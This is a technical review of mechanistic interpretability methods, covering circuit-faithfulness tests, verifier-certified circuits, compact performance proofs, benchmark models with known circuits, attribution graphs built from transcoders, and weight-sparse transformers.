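For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the weakest standard takes 15 checks and the next weakest takes up to 528 million. The weakest needs so few because it allows a binary search. The model is faithful with no components removed and unfaithful with all of them removed, so somewhere in between, removing one more component makes it unfaithful, and halving the range with each check finds such a point. But the resulting circuit may contain any number of useless components besides the one that matters.

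Greedy searches, which delete one component at a time as ACDC does, can stop far too early. Hadad and colleagues prove this with a network that has one input *x* between 0 and 1, three hidden nodes and an output node:

*v*₁ = ReLU(*x*),  *v*₂ = ReLU(*x*),  *v*₃ = *x*,  output = *v*₁ − *v*₂ + *v*₃.

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so every hidden node equals *x* on this range, and the output is *x* − *x* + *x* = *x*. Removing a node means setting it to 0.

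| Hidden nodes kept | Output | Output at *x* = 0.5 | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | *x* | 0.5 | Yes |
| *v*₂ and *v*₃ | 0 | 0 | No |
| *v*₁ and *v*₃ | 2*x* | 1 | No |
| *v*₁ and *v*₂ | 0 | 0 | No |
| *v*₃ alone | *x* | 0.5 | Yes |

Deleting any one node breaks the circuit, so a greedy search keeps all three. But *v*₃ is faithful by itself, because the other two nodes cancel each other out and can be removed together. Adding more cancelling pairs can make the error arbitrarily large. With 50 pairs, the search keeps 101 hidden nodes when one would be enough. Language models contain milder versions of this arrangement, such as the Name Movers and negative heads in GPT-2 small.

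On this range *v*₁ alone is also faithful, since ReLU(*x*) = *x* when *x* isn't negative. The two one-node circuits differ only on negative inputs, where *v*₁ gives 0 and the network gives *x*. So even a proof of faithfulness over the whole range from 0 to 1 can't distinguish between these two equally small circuits unless the range is widened to include negative inputs.

The greedy search fails because adding *v*₂ to a faithful circuit makes it unfaithful. If adding components never did this, one pass through the components would reach a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues show that this condition holds if the circuit must be faithful for every input in a region and every replacement value that a region at least as large can produce. They also assume that a single input could have produced any mixture of activations from different inputs. That seems unlikely in a language model,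 where faithfulness tests create mixtures that no single sentence would produce.

### Circuits with a guarantee

Hadad and colleagues also built a search that proves its circuits are faithful. It pairs the circuit with the full network, gives both the same input, and passes the pair to a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. If the verifier shows that the two sets of logits can never differ by more than a chosen tolerance, the search may delete the component it is testing; otherwise, it keeps the component.

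Each region contains every version of a particular image whose pixels differ from the original by no more than a set amount. The table compares these circuits with those from a search that checks only sampled inputs. Both searches set everything outside the circuit to zero, and each produced 100 circuits per dataset. Circuit size is counted in neurons for the digits and in filters (small pattern detectors) for the other datasets.

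| Images | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Average time for the proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 47% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 10% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

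All the proved circuits hold over their regions by construction, and they are only slightly larger than those found by sampling. The sampled search took less than a third of a second on average, and the proof took about 13,000 times as long for the photographs.

A second experiment varied the replacement values instead of the input. In only 33% to 63% of cases did circuits found with zero or mean ablation stay within the tolerance for every replacement value from the region. The certified circuits always did. They were about the same size, and each took between 3 and 90 minutes to produce. The proof covers a continuous range of replacement values, which partly answers the complaint that a faithfulness score depends on the value used.

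For small circuits, Hadad and colleagues can sometimes also prove that no smaller faithful circuit exists. They look for small groups of components that always break faithfulness when removed together, so any faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each group. If the groups are {A} and {B, C}, a faithful circuit needs at least two components, and if {A, B} is faithful, it is as small as possible. They searched groups of up to three components, and some circuits from the greedy search matched the resulting lower limit.

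The networks are small image classifiers from a yearly competition for verification tools, and the circuits have between about 5 and 66 parts. According to Hadad and colleagues, current verifiers can handle networks with millions of parameters but still have serious trouble with transformers. GPT-2 small is a transformer with about 124 million parameters. Text raises a further problem because a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store" can't be changed by a tiny amount, as a pixel's brightness can. The guarantee also covers only outputs, so it doesn't establish whether a filter in the circuit detects wheels or windows.

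### Proofs of how well a model performs

A proof can also test an explanation, if the explanation is what makes the proof short. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a given figure. Running the model on every possible input would prove this without any understanding of the model, but there are soon too many inputs to run. A model that names the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63 has 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Four tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 give about 6 × 10¹⁸.

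Suppose a researcher believes the model has a head that attends to the largest number and copies it. The researcher can then check the head's attention for each pair of numbers and its copying for each single number, which takes 64² + 64 = 4,160 checks instead of 17 million. If the explanation is wrong, the checks fail or the guaranteed accuracy is poor, so a short proof with a good guarantee is evidence that the researcher understands the model.

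But a short proof gives a weaker guarantee. The explanation never covers everything in the weights, and the proof has to assume that whatever it leaves out does as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors add up, even in small transformers trained for this task. The actual errors mostly cancel, but showing this would require examining them, which would make the proof long again. A larger model has more layers in which worst-case errors can accumulate, so the proof could easily end up guaranteeing nothing.

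### Models with a built-in circuit

Proofs can test an explanation without knowing the correct circuit. Another option is to build a model whose correct circuit is known. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programming language allows only steps that attention heads and MLP layers can carry out, and the compiler gives each of the program's variables its own place in the residual stream, so anyone can read the correct circuit off the program. For example, to compute the proportion of "x" tokens so far, an MLP layer marks each token 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention head averages the marks. For "x a x", the outputs are 1, ½ and ⅔.

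However, compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so InterpBench trains its models instead. The training procedure copies an activation from one run into another and penalises the network if its output differs from what the known algorithm predicts. This makes the interchange test a training objective. The procedure also swaps activations outside the intended circuit and penalises any effect on the output. The weights come from ordinary gradient descent, but the circuit is largely known beforehand.

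InterpBench specifies its circuits as lists of components, but Geng and colleagues wanted to compare edges. Copying the listed edges could leave out contributions that the components make in the original test, so they kept every outgoing edge of each listed component and checked that the outputs still matched. The ten circuits they used have between 72 and 587 edges, and each gives the same answer as its model on 97% to 100% of new prompts.

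Discovery methods do fairly well on these models. They recovered Tracr's proportion circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the answer key for the right kind of ablation, and several of them scored well above random circuits on InterpBench. Researchers have also used the known answers to find faults in the scoring, such as the damaged copies that score higher than the true circuit under zero ablation.

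A good result on a model with a known circuit may not carry over to GPT-2. Most of the compiled transformers that Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined had no measurable interactions, unlike GPT-2 small. Programmers rarely write a backup for each step or a part that works against the answer. InterpBench's training also penalises any component outside the circuit that affects the output, which would include a backup. Replacing everything outside the circuit is therefore fairly harmless in these models, but it is the step most likely to cause trouble in an ordinary one. In the statistical tests by Shi and colleagues, the Tracr circuits passed and the GPT-2 circuits failed, which fits this pattern.

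A poor result is more informative. If a method fails to find a circuit that has no backups or interference, and the answer key matches the ablation, there is little reason to trust the method on a model that has both.

### Published circuits as answer keys

Researchers often test methods on ordinary language models by comparing the results with published circuits, which are themselves uncertain. The IOI circuit fails the completeness test proposed in the paper that introduced it, and it contains unnecessary edges. A method that left out those edges and found the missing heads would score lower for doing both.

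The labels given to heads are no more reliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that receives the heads and MLP layers of a known circuit and has to work out what each one does. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, proposes hypotheses and tests them with patching experiments until it settles on a description. The same model then groups components that seem to share a role. The reference answers came from six published analyses, including those of the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small. GPT-5 judged which published description each of the agent's descriptions matched.

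The agent looked competitive with the human researchers, although it rarely matched them completely. Some of its apparent errors may have been errors in the answer key. One published analysis calls head 2.6 in Pythia 160M a previous-token head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label came from an analysis of the IOI task and could fit better on that task's sentences, but an answer key that omits this condition is at best incomplete. Haklay and colleagues also checked an analysis of how a model tracks which object is in which box, and found that several heads in one large group didn't consistently behave as described.

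Agreement with the key is also hard to interpret. The IOI paper and its successors are public, so a language model may have been trained on them. Haklay and colleagues found evidence that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the published findings for at least one of the six tasks, and that it could guess others from superficial clues. Guessing is easier when there are few roles. The Greater-Than key has only two groups, so assigning components to them at random would be right about half the time.

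The agent's experiments made little difference. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component it analysed, but did no better overall than a simpler system that gave the same model one fixed batch of results and asked for an answer. The first batch may already have contained most of what the model needed, or the model may have relied on what it knew before seeing any results. Comparing final answers with a published key can't distinguish between these explanations.

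A new answer key would avoid recall only until researchers published it, and producing one takes them a lot of time. Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no key. It uses the model to test whether components described as having the same role can replace one another, as they should if the descriptions are right. They present this as a first step that doesn't solve all the problems they found. The measure can't detect an error when two interchangeable heads have the same wrong description.

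## Circuits traced through a replacement model

Most circuits discussed so far consist of whole attention heads and MLP layers, which are hard to label because each takes part in many unrelated behaviours. Often nobody knows what an MLP layer in a circuit contributes. Single neurons are smaller, but many of them also respond to several unrelated things. Researchers at Anthropic worked around this by training a replacement for the MLP layers, built from parts that are easier to label, and tracing circuits through the replacement. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from 2024.

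### Building the substitute and drawing the graph

A transcoder is a network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. It usually has many more units, called features, than the layer has neurons, but training keeps nearly all the features at zero on any given token. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital". Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

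Replacing the real MLP outputs with these predictions gives a replacement model, whose errors build up from layer to layer. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts, though the test was limited to prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

Researchers therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt they study, such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is":

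1. Run the original model and save its attention patterns and the factors by which it normalises the residual stream.
2. Record the difference between each real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.
3. Build a model that uses the features, adds these differences back as constants, and keeps the saved attention patterns and factors fixed.
4. Calculate how much every token, active feature and recorded difference contributes directly to each later feature and to the answer.
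5. Draw the contributions as edges and remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the answer.

The result is an attribution graph, in which the recorded differences are error nodes. Each source contributes its activation multiplied by a weight that is fixed for the prompt, and a feature's input is the sum of the contributions it receives. For example, if a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 0.8. If the other sources contribute 0.5 and −0.1, the "Texas" feature's total input is 1.2.

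In Haiku's graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also has a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". The added constants guarantee that the corrected model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on this prompt, so the match isn't evidence for the graph.

### What is missing from the graph

An error node has no inputs, so tracing stops there. In one example, Haiku refused a prompt that used scrambled letters to ask for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

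Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why the model attends where it does. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes this answer, but not that the model attended to it because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older methods could explain this. For the sentence about Mary and John, a graph would presumably show "Mary" being copied but omit how the S-Inhibition Heads direct attention away from "John", which is most of Wang and colleagues' explanation.

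One remedy is to split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the token that attends and one at the token it attends to. If each token has 100 active features, there are 10,000 pairs. Kamath and colleagues built a version of this method in 2025. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that it made progress on explaining attention but usually didn't give simple circuits, because the computation is spread over many attention heads.

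Pruning removes more of the computation. With the default settings, a graph for completing an acronym had 55 nodes, compared with 236 under lighter pruning. Researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram of the groups they find interesting. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether these diagrams are sufficient for the behaviour, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

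The graph also shows only active features, so it omits suppressed features that can help explain an output. For example, Haiku has features for declining to answer, which other features suppress when it recognises a name. If it recognises the name but lacks the answer, it may make one up, and the graph won't show the suppressed features for declining.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. To calculate them, researchers ignore the signs of the edges and scale each node's inputs to add up to 1. A path's influence is the product of its edge weights, and a node's influence on the answer is the sum of the influences of all paths from it to the answer.

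In a hypothetical graph with a single chain, the prompt's tokens feed feature A, A feeds feature B, and B feeds the answer. A, B and the answer each also receive some input from an error node.

| Node | Influence on the answer | Input from the chain | Input from error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Feature B | 0.8 | 75% | 25% |
| Feature A | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 | 50% | 50% |

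The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the answer that can be traced back to the tokens. Here it is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.30. The *completeness score* is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence. Here it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.6), or 0.71.

Wang and colleagues used "completeness" to mean that a circuit still matches the full model when the same components are knocked out of both. The completeness score for a graph does not measure this. A graph could score 1 and still omit every backup component, because it contains only features that were active on the prompt and no attention heads.

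The replacement score falls with every error along a path, so long paths score badly. On a prompt about telephone interviews, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78. The cross-layer transcoder probably scored much higher on replacement because its paths are shorter. On another prompt, its paths averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders.

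Shorter paths aren't always more accurate, though. When the research model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", it seems to pass "Copenhagen" through many layers, where "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph collapses the "Copenhagen" features into the first layer, so it doesn't show this interaction.

Scores on open models can be higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. But neither score measures whether the features work the way the original model does, and matching the original's outputs doesn't show this either. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model agreed with the original's next token 98.7% of the time. The paper therefore rules out a poor replacement as the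 reason it found no circuit for extracting information at that size. That conclusion is too strong, because a replacement can produce the same token through a different computation.

### Checking a graph in the original model

To test the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, made Haiku answer "Sacramento". The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects.

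The change from Austin to Sacramento is good evidence that these features influence the answer in the way the graph predicts. The drop in the "Texas" features is weaker evidence. If "Dallas" features feed directly into "Texas" features, then with attention fixed, suppressing the "Dallas" features must weaken the "Texas" features, because the researchers measure both with the same transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the effects further along the chain are the real test.

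There they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph predicted. They found reasonable but far from perfect agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Some of that agreement may be automatic, since the ablations covered three layers at a time and direct effects within those layers are guaranteed. When they made the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original, the resulting shifts in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later (1 means the same direction). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Long chains of reasoning are therefore the least certain part of a graph, though they are often what researchers want to find.

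The individual experiments are also fairly easy to pass. Researchers usually change whole groups of features, check only the direction of the effect, and report the layer at which the change works best. Setting features to zero is often not enough to change the answer, so researchers set them to negative multiples of their normal values, which can push the model's activations outside their usual range. Ameisen and colleagues think this is necessary because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

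Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. This is a rough personal estimate with no stated criterion, and the cases they published are the successes. They say that even these cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one case, Haiku has to rhyme with "grab it", and features for "rabbit" become active before it starts the line. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either Haiku didn't plan or the transcoder had no feature for the word. Hanna and Ameisen have since studied planned rhymes using two conditions that a claim of planning must meet. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes these conditions as requiring that the features predict the word before the model writes it and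 causally affect that word.

Each graph also covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Labels can also be wrong. For addition, they could check a feature against every pair of numbers up to 99. They found that a feature they thought detected any sum ending in 5 was actually for adding a 6 and a 9.

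### Whether the features belong to the model

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested how much of a transcoder corresponds to anything in the MLP layer it imitates. In 13 open transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, they found that many features were close copies of single neurons. These copies were a minority of features but made up around half of all activations in late layers.

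The features that were not neuron copies did poorly in two tests. The first measured how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's responses and those of the MLP layer was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron copies alone matched that figure, while the other features reached only about 0.05. The second test compared pairs of trained transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Each transcoder had a million features, but only about 22,000 appeared in both members of a pair, and nearly half of those were neuron copies.

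This suggests that many nodes in an attribution graph may reflect the transcoder's training more than the model. However, the evidence comes from tiny changes rather than ablations, and the main results cover only single-layer transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski also have preliminary evidence from two small cross-layer transcoders, in which the features that write most to later layers resemble neurons least. They take this as a sign that the links between layers are unfaithful. But this evidence is indirect, because a feature that combines the work of several layers could hardly match a single neuron.

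Neurons may be good enough for tracing circuits without transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found neurons clearly worse than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same for unmodified neurons, but after they trained a simple linear correction, a layer's few dozen most active neurons preserved the model's output probabilities better than transcoders did. Transcoders still reconstructed the activations more accurately and were much better at picking out specific two-word phrases. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues trace circuits directly through neurons.

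Yavuz describes a demonstration in which the company Goodfire used an attribution graph to find 18 "Lion King" neurons in Qwen 3 32B. Removing them changed the model's answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 after this removal, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons. This shows that the group matters, though Yavuz's experiments suggest that such groups are often not unique.

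### Training models to have simple circuits

Gao's team trains sparse models that are easier to trace directly, so it doesn't need a replacement model. After each training step, the team keeps only the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains, so each neuron has few connections.

Gao and colleagues tested these models on 20 small Python tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that still did the task well when everything else was fixed at its average value. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model with similar overall performance. Removing a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

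The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's activation, which determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

Another circuit led to a correct prediction about when the model would fail. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so the model should fail on long nested lists. The full model did fail on them, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

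Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect to build frontier models this way. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The ordinary model had only four layers, and a second example worked less well.

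Even with so few connections, the search can find a circuit that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. That is only about 20 more nodes than it needed for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

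Some circuits for real tasks were wrong as well. In one test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The two names in the prompts used to find the circuits always had opposite genders, so a circuit could answer correctly by matching the first name's gender or by picking the opposite of the second's. Repeated searches produced 77 circuits that all scored well on these prompts. On new prompts where both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun.

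Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but says that replacing activations with their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, may give more faithful ones. The results are evidence against the search method and leave open whether sparse training is useful. A commenter on the post suggests ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the parts outside the circuit, so that the search can't rely on one particular set of errors cancelling out. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than these circuits, because their pruning doesn't directly reward the right answer, but wants someone to check whether they lead to wrong predictions about new prompts.
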